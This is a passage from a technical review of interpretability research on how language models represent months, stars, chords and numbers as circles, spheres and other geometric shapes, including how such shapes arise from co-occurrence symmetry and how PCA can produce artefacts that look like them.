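They also checked for a three-dimensional map that includes each star's distance. Distance from the centre of the sphere had no consistent relation to a star's real distance. It mainly depended on the type of object, with constellations farther out and stars closer in.

The sphere depends heavily on the prompts. Berdnikov and Liokumovich kept only prompts about close neighbours in the night sky, partly because these gave better results, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. With generic prompts such as "the temperature of X is", the signal almost disappeared from the first eight components and was weak even in the first 32.

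The sphere may reflect the answer the model is about to give. The activations come from the point where the model has to name a neighbour, and stars with the same neighbours have similar answers. If so, the model need not be using a stored map. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open whether the sphere's directions correspond to particular output words.

OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss-120b scored much lower than the other six models, and its scores fell further when the researchers put the prompts into the chat format that OpenAI had used to train it. Yet when they asked it directly for coordinates, it located over 70 per cent of the objects to within one degree. The other models that reason before they answer were similarly accurate. A model can therefore locate objects in the sky accurately without this sphere, and the sphere the researchers decoded is far too coarse to supply such precise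 answers.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not intervene on the activations, so their results support only the shape claim. The action claim would be hard even to state for these data, because the set of stars doesn't share the sphere's symmetry. A rotation of the sky takes most stars to places where there is no star, whereas every shift of the calendar takes each month to another month.

### Finding manifolds without labels

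The researchers in the sky study knew which shape to look for. Researchers searching for unknown manifolds have to start from the activations alone, and they usually use sparse autoencoders. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how well these work.

An autoencoder can capture a manifold with a small fixed group of directions that span it, such as two for a ring in a plane. Or it can tile the manifold with many directions, each active on only one stretch, such as one for Monday and another for Tuesday. Bhalla and colleagues describe an intermediate case, which they call dilution, where many directions overlap and no small group covers the whole manifold.

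They proved that an idealised autoencoder captures a manifold if it meets three conditions: exactly $k$ of its directions span the $k$-dimensional space that contains the manifold, its reconstruction error is low, and the cosine similarity between any two directions is below $1/(2k-1)$. For a ring in a plane, $k = 2$ and this limit is one third. If ten directions are spaced evenly around a ring, neighbouring directions are 36 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.81, so an autoencoder that tiles a ring this way fails the third condition.

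They then trained five designs of autoencoder on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concepts such as days, colours, temperatures and years. On average, rebuilding a manifold took far more directions than the space containing it has dimensions, a pattern they call dilution. When the concept was years, some directions were active for one year in every ten and tracked the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who examined these directions one at a time would probably not notice the curve.

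Directions that cover distant parts of the same manifold can point in very different ways, so grouping by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, may separate them. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping directions for colours, days and temperatures. Cosine similarity did not recover the three groups. Two measures of which directions are active together worked best. One was an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It estimates how strongly each pair of directions is linked, after allowing for how often each is active and for indirect links through other directions. It can also detect pairs that tend not to be active together, such as, perhaps, the directions for Monday and Thursday.

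The comparison was small, with only three directions for each concept, but it may help explain why Engels and colleagues found so few rings. When Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model to search without labels, they recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and a previously unreported one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

They also have some evidence that the model uses this geometry. When they moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's next-token probabilities changed smoothly. But their search doesn't test for group structure, and it picks out temperatures, which have no cycle, as readily as weekdays.

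## How symmetry in the training data produces these shapes

In ordinary text, January appears near February more often than near July. Every month roughly follows this pattern, appearing most often near its neighbours in the calendar and least often near the month half a year away. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) argues that this regularity is enough to produce the ring of months, and that similar regularities produce the curve of years and the maps of places. Its proofs concern word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector.

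### From word counts to coordinates

Write $P_i$ for the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ for the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ appear within 16 words of each other. If two words were unrelated, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from this with

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

A pair scores 0 if it co-occurs as often as expected by chance, 1 if it co-occurs three times that often, and −2 if it never co-occurs.

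Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that training a word-embedding model such as word2vec comes close to solving a standard problem in linear algebra. The problem is to find one vector per word so that the dot product of any two words' vectors is as close as possible to the entry for those words in $M$. The solution uses the eigenvectors of $M$. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, that multiplication by $M$ only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. A $d$-dimensional embedding uses the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The coordinates of "January" are its entries in these scaled eigenvectors.

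If the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce $M$ exactly, the geometry of the months depends only on their 12-by-12 block of $M$, so one can ignore the rest of the vocabulary and work out the eigenvectors of that block.

### The four seasons

A smaller example shows why a circle appears. Suppose that each season scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons before and after it, and 0 with the opposite season. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix is

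$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&0\\0&0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, so moving every season on by one leaves the matrix unchanged. The eigenvectors are waves around the year:

| Frequency | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 (cosine) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
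| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3, or 1 backwards (sine) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The frequency-0 eigenvector gives every season the same coordinate, so subtracting the average before finding principal components removes it. The frequency-2 eigenvector has eigenvalue 0, so it contributes nothing. In the two remaining coordinates, after scaling, winter is at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71). The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the matrix contains only similarities between pairs.

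The same thing happens for any cycle in which similarity depends only on distance. Multiplying a wave by the matrix replaces its value at month $m$ with a weighted sum of its values at other months, and the months $d$ steps ahead and $d$ steps behind get the same weight. Writing $w_k$ for $30k$ degrees, these two values sum to

$$\cos w_k(m+d)+\cos w_k(m-d)=2\cos(w_kd)\,\cos(w_km).$$

The right-hand side is the original wave times a number that doesn't depend on $m$, so the wave is an eigenvector whatever the similarities are. The similarities determine only the eigenvalues, which set the size of each circle.

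A small change to the example also explains the bend in the ring of months. If neighbouring seasons score 0.4 instead of 0.5, the frequency-2 eigenvalue rises from 0 to 0.2. Winter and summer then move up by 0.22 in a third dimension, and spring and autumn move down by the same amount. The circle becomes the rim of a saddle, which researchers often compare to a Pringle crisp.

Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee a visible circle. If every pair of different seasons scored 0.5, all three remaining eigenvalues would be 0.5 and the seasons would sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. A circle dominates when similarity falls off gradually with distance, because this gives slow waves larger eigenvalues than fast ones. Karkada and colleagues found that, for months and years, the fall is close to exponential. In that case, the amplitude of a wave is approximately

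$$a_k=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}},$$

where $k$ here measures how fast the wave oscillates and $\sigma$ how slowly similarity falls with distance.

They tested this on word embeddings for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia. The months formed the predicted loop, and so did all 365 dates of the year when the researchers treated each date as a single word. They had to leave "May" out when computing the principal components of the months, because its other meaning distorts its vector. The theory predicts relative amplitudes better than absolute ones. The simplest proof assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but in real text $M$ has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

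### Years, maps and ripples

Years have a first and a last member, so their matrix doesn't wrap around. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for similarity that falls exponentially. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they don't complete whole numbers of cycles. From the first year to the last, the slowest wave completes between half a cycle and one cycle, and the next completes between one and one and a half. These two waves trace an open loop. Faster waves have smaller amplitudes and add ripples in further dimensions, so a curve that looks simple in two principal components winds more in three.

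In the embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020, the components followed the predicted curves except for kinks around the two world wars. Wikipedia discusses those years so much that their co-occurrences don't follow the general pattern. The kinks support the theory because they appear where the co-occurrence statistics break the symmetry.

The waves also explain why linear probes can read dates and places from activations. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so a probe can recover the years even if they don't lie along a straight axis. On a long cyclic sequence, the slowest frequency can account for 61 per cent of the variation in position, the first three for 83 per cent and the first ten for 94 per cent. Karkada and colleagues proved that the squared error of the best probe falls at least as fast as $1/r$, where $r$ is the number of principal components it reads. For positions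 on a two-dimensional map, the rate is $1/\sqrt r$.

This proof assumes a sequence that wraps around, but the researchers tested its prediction on the years 1900 to 2020. They repeatedly fitted probes to 60 randomly chosen years. As the number of components increased, the error on those years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the other years rose to a peak at 60 components, where the probe had just enough weights to fit every training year exactly. A probe can therefore fit its training years very closely and still predict other years poorly.

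Places on a map are unevenly spaced, so the researchers computed the eigenvectors for the 48 contiguous US states numerically. They assumed that the similarity of two states falls exponentially with distance and chose the rate by eye. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues varied slowly across the country, one roughly from side to side and others in broader patterns of highs and lows. The researchers found similar patterns in word embeddings, in a model that turns whole texts into vectors, and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In Gemma, they set aside the first component because it mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

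### Removing the co-occurrences between months

If the circle came only from months appearing near other months, removing those co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence that contains two months, but in the experiment they edited the matrix instead of the text. They set the entry for every pair of months to 0, the value it would have if months co-occurred only by chance. This is cleaner because deleting sentences would also change how often months appear near other words.

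The months still formed a circle, in the right order, in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The dot products between their vectors were even close to the values the researchers had deleted. With 1,000 dimensions, an embedding can't fit all the entries for 25,000 words separately, so it keeps the patterns that many entries share. The months' positions must therefore also be implicit in how the months co-occur with the rest of the vocabulary.

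### The season as a hidden variable

To explain this, Karkada and colleagues suppose that the time of year affects many words. "Ski" appears more often in passages about winter, and "beach" in passages about summer. In their model, every passage has a time of year $t$, every seasonal word has a peak time $t_i$, and the probability of the word is

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big(1+g(t-t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ is largest at zero and falls off symmetrically on both sides. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

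$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,\big(1+K(t_i-t_j)\big)$$

for some function $K$. The co-occurrence of two words thus depends only on the distance between their peaks. The symmetry that the first proof had to assume follows here from a common cause.

The model also explains why the circle is robust. With $N$ seasonal words, the eigenvalues of the slow waves grow in proportion to $N$, as do the gaps between them. Editing the co-occurrences between months changes 144 entries regardless of $N$, so when $N$ is large, the change is too small to disturb the main eigenvectors.

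The researchers checked this with a much smaller matrix containing the 12 months and ten seasonal words, again with the months' own co-occurrences set to 0. The months formed a circle in the right order, but not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. Adding more non-month words reduced the error in the reconstructed circle, and seasonal words reduced it faster than random ones. The researchers had selected the seasonal words by comparing them with the months' embeddings, so these words were certain to carry some information about the calendar. The comparison with random words shows that the information is spread across the vocabulary but concentrated in seasonal words, as the model predicts.

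Real words vary in many ways besides season. When words in the model also had independent yes-or-no attributes, such as singular or plural, the seasonal waves kept their own eigenvectors, so the circle can coexist with other structure in the same embedding.

### From cycles to any group

Storan and colleagues replaced distance around a cycle with a general symmetry condition. Suppose that a group acts on a set of words and that, for every element $g$ and every pair of words $x$ and $y$,

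$$M_{gx,\,gy}=M_{xy}.$$

Suppose also that the group can move any word to any other in exactly one way, as the twelve shifts do with the months. If we choose one word as a starting point, each word corresponds to one group element. Storan and colleagues proved that, for any finite group, the coordinates of the word for $g$ are entries of the matrices $\rho(g)$ for the group's irreps, up to a choice of axes. The text determines the eigenvalues. These set the size of each block of coordinates, and so determine which blocks are too small to be kept in an embedding with few dimensions.

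For the months, for example, the first column of the rotation matrix $R^m$ gives the position of month $m$ on the circle. For groups where the order of multiplication matters, the columns are longer, or two sets of words share a plane. Like the proof for waves, the proof uses the fact that multiplying the matrix entries of an irrep by $M$ only rescales them if the coordinates are chosen suitably. A version with integrals instead of sums covers compact groups, such as rotations in three dimensions.

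Storan and colleagues first repeated the test on months with text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The average entry of $M$ for all pairs the same number of months apart explained 87 per cent of the variation between entries, so the symmetry is approximate but strong. Exact symmetry would give the two directions of each circle equal eigenvalues. The measured values were 2.17 and 1.59 for frequency 1 and 0.88 and 0.76 for frequency 2. To separate the month from the verb, they kept "may" only when a number or another month stood next to it, or when two numbers followed it. This discarded 84 per cent of its occurrences. Without this step, the average cosine similarity with the predicted positions falls from the 0.96 given earlier to 0.90.

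### Bach's chords

A test on chords involves a group that is not cyclic. Of the three-note chords called triads, 12 are major and 12 are minor. Transposition moves every note of a chord up by the same number of semitones, and inversion here means turning the pattern of notes upside down, which exchanges major and minor. Together, these operations form a group of 24 elements with the same structure as the symmetries of a regular 12-sided polygon. Inverting and then transposing a chord generally gives a different result from transposing and then inverting it.

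Storan and colleagues extracted about 24,000 chords from 371 chorales by Bach and treated them as words in a text. They averaged each set of entries of $M$ that the group makes equivalent, which reduced 300 independent numbers to 19 that explained 82.2 per cent of the variation in $M$. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. Allowing transposition but not inversion left 26 numbers, which explained 83.0 per cent, so including inversion symmetry barely reduces accuracy. Another group from music theory, PLR, also left 19 numbers, but they explained only 44.2 per cent.

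The theorem predicts that the major and minor chords form two circles of equal radius in the same plane, one rotated relative to the other. In the main plane of the embeddings, the 24 chords matched their predicted positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for randomly relabelled chords. The similarity was 0.94 in the second plane and 0.80 in the third.

The main plane has frequency 5, so moving up one semitone turns a chord by 150 degrees. Moving up a perfect fifth, which is seven semitones, turns it by 1,050 degrees, 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours. This arrangement is the circle of fifths, which musicians use to describe how keys are related. Other researchers had already found it in embeddings of chords from popular songs.

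Once $M$ has the symmetry, the theorem largely guarantees the match, so the 0.98 adds little to the 82.2 per cent. Predictions for unseen music are more informative. Estimated from 12 chorales, the symmetric model predicted the embeddings of held-out chorales with a cosine similarity of 0.89. Without the symmetry, the researchers needed about 50 chorales to do as well. The group structure helped the researchers predict embeddings for new music, but this doesn't show that a network with these embeddings would itself generalise better.

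They also found the two circles in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences. Its chords matched the predicted positions with a similarity of 0.91. The researchers chose the layer where the structure was clearest and estimated the circles' sizes from the model's own activations. The result shows that the activations are nearly symmetric, as the theory suggests, but the researchers did not predict them from the corpus in advance.

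### The night sky again

The theory also applies to Berdnikov and Liokumovich's finding that several models place stars and constellations on a sphere. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the eigenvectors are approximately spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of Fourier modes. The three harmonics of degree 1 are the ordinary coordinates of a point on the sphere. There are five harmonics of degree 2, including one that is high at both poles and low around the equator, and seven of degree 3.

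Storan and colleagues looked for these patterns in the activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had published. In Mistral Large 2, the first four principal components were mostly of degree 1, the next four were mostly of degree 2, and degree 3 appeared after that. The researchers then chose the best-fitting directions among these components and measured how closely they matched the objects' true positions. The average cosine similarity was 0.92 for degree 1 and 0.73 for degree 2, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 when they shuffled the objects.

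Five of the seven models showed this ordering, and in those the angle between two objects explained 40 to 58 per cent of the variation in how similar their activations were. The angle explained 24 per cent in Mixtral, which the researchers call borderline, and 7 per cent in gpt-oss-120b, where the degrees appeared in no clear order.

They conclude that the models represent spherical harmonics rather than a sphere, but the two descriptions are more compatible than this suggests. The degree-1 coordinates form a sphere, and the higher degrees bend that surface through extra dimensions, as the frequency-2 circle bends the ring of months. The reanalysis adds detail that the original study had not looked for, without overturning the finding that a sphere is present.

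To connect the shape to text, Storan and colleagues needed a corpus in which co-occurrence reflects position in the sky. In text8, a corpus of general Wikipedia text, the correlation between $M$ and the true closeness of objects was only 0.01, partly because many star names, such as "peacock", have other meanings. They then tested 24 old astronomy books and kept the four with a statistically significant correlation. These four were guides that lead the reader from one object to the next. Their embeddings placed 39 objects on a rough sphere, with a cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. The degree-2 pattern was barely stronger than chance.

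The researchers selected the books for a correlation with the true positions, so finding a sphere in them is less surprising. About one book in 24 would pass the test by chance, so four is still more than expected. The books show that some text contains the necessary statistics, but not that a language model learned its sphere from such text. Storan and colleagues estimate from simulations that the model's sharper sphere would require 32 to 64 times as much data as the books contain. They consider it plausible that the models were trained on that much, but had no access to the training data.

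### From word embeddings to transformers

Both teams' theorems apply to models whose vectors come from factorising a co-occurrence matrix. A transformer instead computes a new vector for each word in each context. The main evidence that the same explanation applies to transformers is that their activations have the predicted shapes. For example, Gemma's representations of months and years resemble the predicted curves, but years that share their last digits also have unusually similar representations, because each digit is a separate token.

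Other work gives some reasons for the match. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which language models learn correlations between pairs of tokens before more complex ones, so later learning may build on the geometry formed by these early correlations. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the average changes attention makes to representations from layer to layer correlate strongly with co-occurrence statistics.

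*Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) extends the argument from nearby word pairs to next-token prediction. It studies a simplified model that treats the vectors for whole contexts as free variables, leaving out the layers that would compute them. The paper proves that if the table of correct next-token probabilities stays the same when every weekday is shifted by one, the best output weights and context vectors have the same cyclic symmetry. The proof describes the best possible solution, not the path that training takes through a real transformer.

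The main gap in this explanation is the effect of context. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the bare word "May", its vector stayed out of line with those of the other months through all the layers. In the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer. A fixed table of word counts can't account for this change. It also can't explain why the sphere in the night sky example is prominent only if the prompt asks what lies near an object. Storan and colleagues refer to "effective" statistics to deal with this, but they don't derive those statistics from the training text.

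Their theory also covers only families of words with a symmetry. They acknowledge that many families have none, and that it may be unclear what the symmetry would be for most of language.

### Structure from the corpus and structure for computation

The months lie on a circle in a word-embedding model, even though the model is just a list of vectors and performs no calendar arithmetic. Such a circle can therefore reflect the training text without the model having learned any group operation. Networks trained on modular addition also form circles, but there the irreps come from the task.

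The statistics can even make the action claim true. If shifting the months leaves $M$ unchanged, it also leaves the dot products between their vectors unchanged. Some fixed rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, then moves every month's vector to the next month's, and these maps compose as the shifts do. Finding such maps in a language model would therefore confirm only that its vectors have this symmetry, and the use claim would remain open. GPT-2 has the rings but can hardly do calendar arithmetic, which is consistent with this.

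Karkada and colleagues still argue that the geometry has a computational role, writing that representations matter "because the model exploits their geometric structure during the forward-pass computation". They treat where the geometry comes from and how the model uses it as separate research programmes. On this view, the circle comes from text statistics, and training can then produce layers that use it. Their result on probes makes this plausible, because a later layer could read a position from a few components with a weighted sum.

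For evidence that models use these shapes, Berdnikov and Liokumovich rely on other researchers' experiments, including the substitutions on the calendar ring by Engels and colleagues. They also cite work on how a model decides where to break a line of text. By their account, the model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve, and attention heads twist the curve to compare the count with the line's width. A running character count is not a word and has no row in a table of word co-occurrences, so its curve needs an explanation beyond the one for months. The demands of the prediction task are an obvious candidate.

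Neither Karkada and colleagues nor Storan and colleagues tested whether a language model needs the symmetry in its training text to do calendar arithmetic. One could train two models on texts that differ only in how months co-occur, then compare their circles and their answers. If the model trained without the symmetry had no circle but still answered correctly, it would have another way to do the arithmetic.

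## When a visible pattern is not usable structure

A language model's number embeddings can contain a regular pattern that is of little use to the model. In a large text, the frequency of numbers rises and falls with a period of ten as the numbers increase, probably because writers favour round numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same period in the number embeddings of every language model they examined. They then tested whether the embeddings sort numbers by their last digit.

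### Spikes in number embeddings

Fu and colleagues took the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in Llama 3, and treated each coordinate as a signal that varies with the number. They used a Fourier transform to split each signal into waves, then added up the power of each wave over all coordinates. The totals spiked at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The spikes appeared in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in models that don't use attention, and in classical word embeddings. They also appeared in the raw counts of each number in the training text.

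To test for usable structure, the researchers fitted linear probes that predict a number's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and other moduli. They report Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100. They trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens:

| Source of the number vectors | Kappa, modulo 2 | Kappa, modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|
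| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent design) | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent design) | chance | chance |
| Raw frequencies | chance | chance |

A kappa of 85 modulo 10 means the probe gets about 87 per cent of last digits right. All four sources have similar spikes, and the LSTM has more power at period 10 than the transformer.

### Why a spike is necessary but not sufficient

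Suppose we sort $N$ numbers into $T$ classes by their remainder $r$ after division by $T$. Write $\mu_r$ for the average embedding of class $r$, $\mu$ for the overall average, and $\Phi_T$ for the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics (periods $T/2$, $T/3$ and so on). When $T$ divides $N$,

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N}=\frac1T\sum_{r}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2.$$

This holds because a wave with one of these periods has the same value at every member of a class, so averaging over the class leaves it unchanged. All other waves average to zero, except the constant one, which is the same for every class. The power therefore measures how far apart the class averages are.

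If $\Phi_T$ is zero, the averages coincide and a probe fitted by logistic regression can't do better than chance. In this sense, power at period $T$ is necessary. (A hand-picked threshold could still partly separate classes with equal averages but different spreads.)

It isn't sufficient, because a probe also needs the members of each class to stay together. Fu and colleagues proved this with embeddings that have a single coordinate. They write each number as $n=r+mT$, where $m$ counts the complete blocks of $T$ below it, and set

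$$e(n)=Ar+Bm.$$

For the numbers 0 to 24 with $T=5$ and $A=1$, two choices of $B$ give:

| | $B=0.1$ | $B=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 |
| Positions of 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 |
| Gap between neighbouring class averages | 1 | 1 |
| Variance between classes | 2 | 2 |
| Variance within classes | 0.02 | 50 |
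| Best accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | at most 36% |

The classes form five separate clusters when $B=0.1$ but interleave when $B=5$, with one member of each class in any run of five consecutive numbers. With five classes, a linear classifier can divide the line into at most five intervals, one per class. It therefore gets at most nine of the 25 numbers right, which is one in five plus up to four extra at the boundaries. Over a longer range of numbers, this limit approaches chance.

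With $B=5$, the formula reduces to $e(n)=n$, the ordinary number line. Its power at period 5 is the same as before, but there is no visible spike because a straight line has power at every frequency. The spike remains with other values. For the numbers 0 to 999, with $T=10$, $A=5$ and $B=31$, the power at period 10 is roughly two and a half times that at neighbouring frequencies, but no linear classifier labels more than 10.9 per cent of the numbers correctly.

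In the small example, the variance between classes is 100 times the variance within them when $B=0.1$, and 0.04 times when $B=5$. For embeddings with many coordinates, the corresponding measure is the largest value of this ratio along any direction. The LSTM's ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's, even though the LSTM had the stronger spike.

### What makes the classes separable

Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer under several restrictions to find out which information in the text matters. Some restrictions changed the numbers in the text, and others limited which tokens the model could combine.

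| Change | Kappa, modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Context limited to two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | chance |

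The spikes were nearly identical in every case. Token frequencies alone can produce them, while separable classes depend on the words around a number and on other numbers nearby. This fits the co-occurrence account of the months' circle, but word embeddings trained on the same text reached a kappa of only 27 to 29. The transformer did better even when no two numbers could interact, so it extracts more from the text than those embeddings.

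The choice of optimiser also matters. The transformer's score of 85 came from training with Muon, whereas the LSTM used the more common AdamW. With AdamW, the transformer scored 72, still far above the LSTM. Muon also helped Gated DeltaNet, but Mamba-2, another recurrent design, scored slightly higher with AdamW. The LSTM's failure isn't inherent to recurrence, since adding residual connections, which let each layer pass its input on alongside its output, raised its kappa to 85 modulo 2 and 39 modulo 10.

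The tokeniser's effect is clearest in transformers trained only on addition. When numbers had up to nine digits, the tokeniser split them into three-digit pieces, so each piece of the answer was the sum of the two corresponding pieces, plus any carry, modulo 1,000. Probes on these networks recovered values modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly with both optimisers. When every number and sum fitted into one token, no sum wrapped round at 1,000, and probe accuracy stayed near chance.

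Training on other number bases changed which remainders the probes could read. In base 15 the probes could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, and in base 16 they found none. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that $\mathbb{Z}_{10}$ and $\mathbb{Z}_{15}$ split into smaller cyclic groups but $\mathbb{Z}_{16}$ does not. This seems incomplete, because a sum modulo 16 still determines whether the answer is odd or even.

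Eight existing language models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, passed the test that the LSTM failed, each with a kappa above 99 modulo 10. Remainders modulo 7 were harder. Llama 3 8B did no better than chance, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.

Even a perfect score from a linear probe wouldn't establish group structure, because the probe can separate ten clusters that have no cyclic order. Fu and colleagues came closer to establishing it with a circular probe, which projects the embeddings onto a plane and reads the last digit from the angle. It was 84 per cent accurate for the network trained on nine-digit addition and 11 per cent for the one trained on single-token addition. This supports a circular arrangement of the digits in the first network, but they did not test whether applying the map for "add 3" and then the map for "add 4" gives the same result as the map for "add 7".

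### Waves produced by principal components

Plots of principal components can show waves even when no cycle underlies the data. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes independent random steps in a space with many dimensions. Over a long walk of $n$ steps, its position at step $t$ along the $k$th principal component approaches a multiple of

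$$\cos(\pi kt/n),$$

and that component accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The first three shares are 61, 15 and 7 per cent.

The first component therefore completes half a cycle over the walk, and the second completes a full cycle. Since $\cos 2x=2\cos^2x-1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, often called a horseshoe. Other pairs of components trace more complicated figures known as Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely, although every step was random.

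Smoothness is enough to produce this effect. When points become less similar as they get further apart in time, the first principal components are slow waves. The years in word embeddings follow waves for much the same reason. Those waves describe the embeddings correctly, but they show only that similarity falls with distance in time. The ring of twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 may be a horseshoe of this kind.

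Neuroscientists had already encountered the problem in recordings of brain activity. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all carry the same bump-shaped signal $z(t)$ with slightly different delays. For a small delay $\tau$,

$$z(t+\tau)\approx z(t)+\tau z'(t),$$

so the delays add a second component shaped like the signal's rate of change. Plotted against each other, a bump and its rate of change trace a loop, although there is only one signal and it doesn't repeat. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* shows a horseshoe in simulated neurons that differ only in their delays.

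*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses these effects in a commentary on Shinn's paper about "phantom oscillations". It illustrates the wider problem with three data sets that have identical principal components: a plain cloud, a set of clusters, and a dinosaur drawn with one continuous line. The dinosaur data are one-dimensional, but their principal components don't show this.

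Researchers can guard against artefacts by comparing the result with artificial data that keep the suspected cause of the artefact but lack the structure of interest. The study of reaching compared rotations in the recordings with rotations in artificial data with the same covariance. Researchers can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the plot. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) treats turning points in a plot of training as meaningful only because the loss on out-of-distribution inputs changed in a matching way.

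*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The embeddings of these numbers formed a helix in their first three principal components. Keeping only a few components preserved most of the network's accuracy, which the researchers count as evidence that the helix is not an artefact. This evidence is weak, because placing the numbers in order would help prediction and would also produce waves in the components. The separation of odd numbers from even ones in the embeddings is stronger evidence, because a smooth ordering can't explain a sharp difference between neighbours. Changing the helix's length and radius also changed the predicted binding energies in distinct ways.

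Plotting the wrong pair of principal components can also hide a circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* plots pairs of components from a network that has learned modular addition. Two components with frequency 35 form a circle, but pairing one of them with a component of frequency 8 gives a Lissajous curve. A Fourier transform of each component shows which ones share a frequency. Mismatched pairs may explain why some embeddings failed Zhong and colleagues' test for circularity.

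Comparing the variances of the first two components can also help to tell a cycle from an artefact. In a random walk, the first component has four times the variance of the second, whereas the two directions of a circle should have roughly equal variance, as they did for the months in text8.

### Whether the points form a manifold

The assumption that activations lie on a manifold can also be wrong. In 2025, Robinson and colleagues reported that token embeddings fail statistical tests of the manifold hypothesis.

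A manifold has the same dimension around every point, and that dimension affects how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the search radius. Doubling a small radius doubles the number of neighbours if points are evenly spread along a curve, and quadruples it if they are evenly spread over a surface. Where two curves cross, or a curve meets a surface, nearby points do not form a manifold. A vocabulary may well contain such places, because a token like "May" belongs with both months and verbs.

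A failure of this kind is evidence against describing the whole vocabulary as one smooth shape with one intrinsic dimension. The tokens for the months could still form a circle, because a small family of tokens can lie on a smooth curve within a larger set that is not a manifold.

A smooth curve can be drawn through any small set of points, so finding one through the twelve months does not show that the curve continues between them. Evidence that it does has to come from intermediate values, such as dates. Engels and colleagues provided this kind of evidence for the days of the week, using phrases such as "very early on Monday".

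### Measurements that depend on how the weights are written

Yao and colleagues point out that rewriting a network's weights can change the angles between its queries or keys without changing any output. Suppose two key vectors in an attention layer are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. If we multiply the first coordinate of every key by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every query by 10, the dot product of every query and key stays the same, and so does the network's output. But the keys are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are only about 11 degrees apart.

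Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. This rules out most such rewrites, but one can still rescale each pair separately. A circle within one pair would then change only in size, but a circle spread over several pairs could change shape.

These rewrites do not affect the residual stream, so they give no reason to doubt angles measured there. Most of the rings described earlier come from the residual stream or from embeddings.

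Yao and colleagues also sort common measurements by the changes of coordinates that they survive:

| Change of coordinates | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Exact rank; the dimension in which two subspaces intersect |
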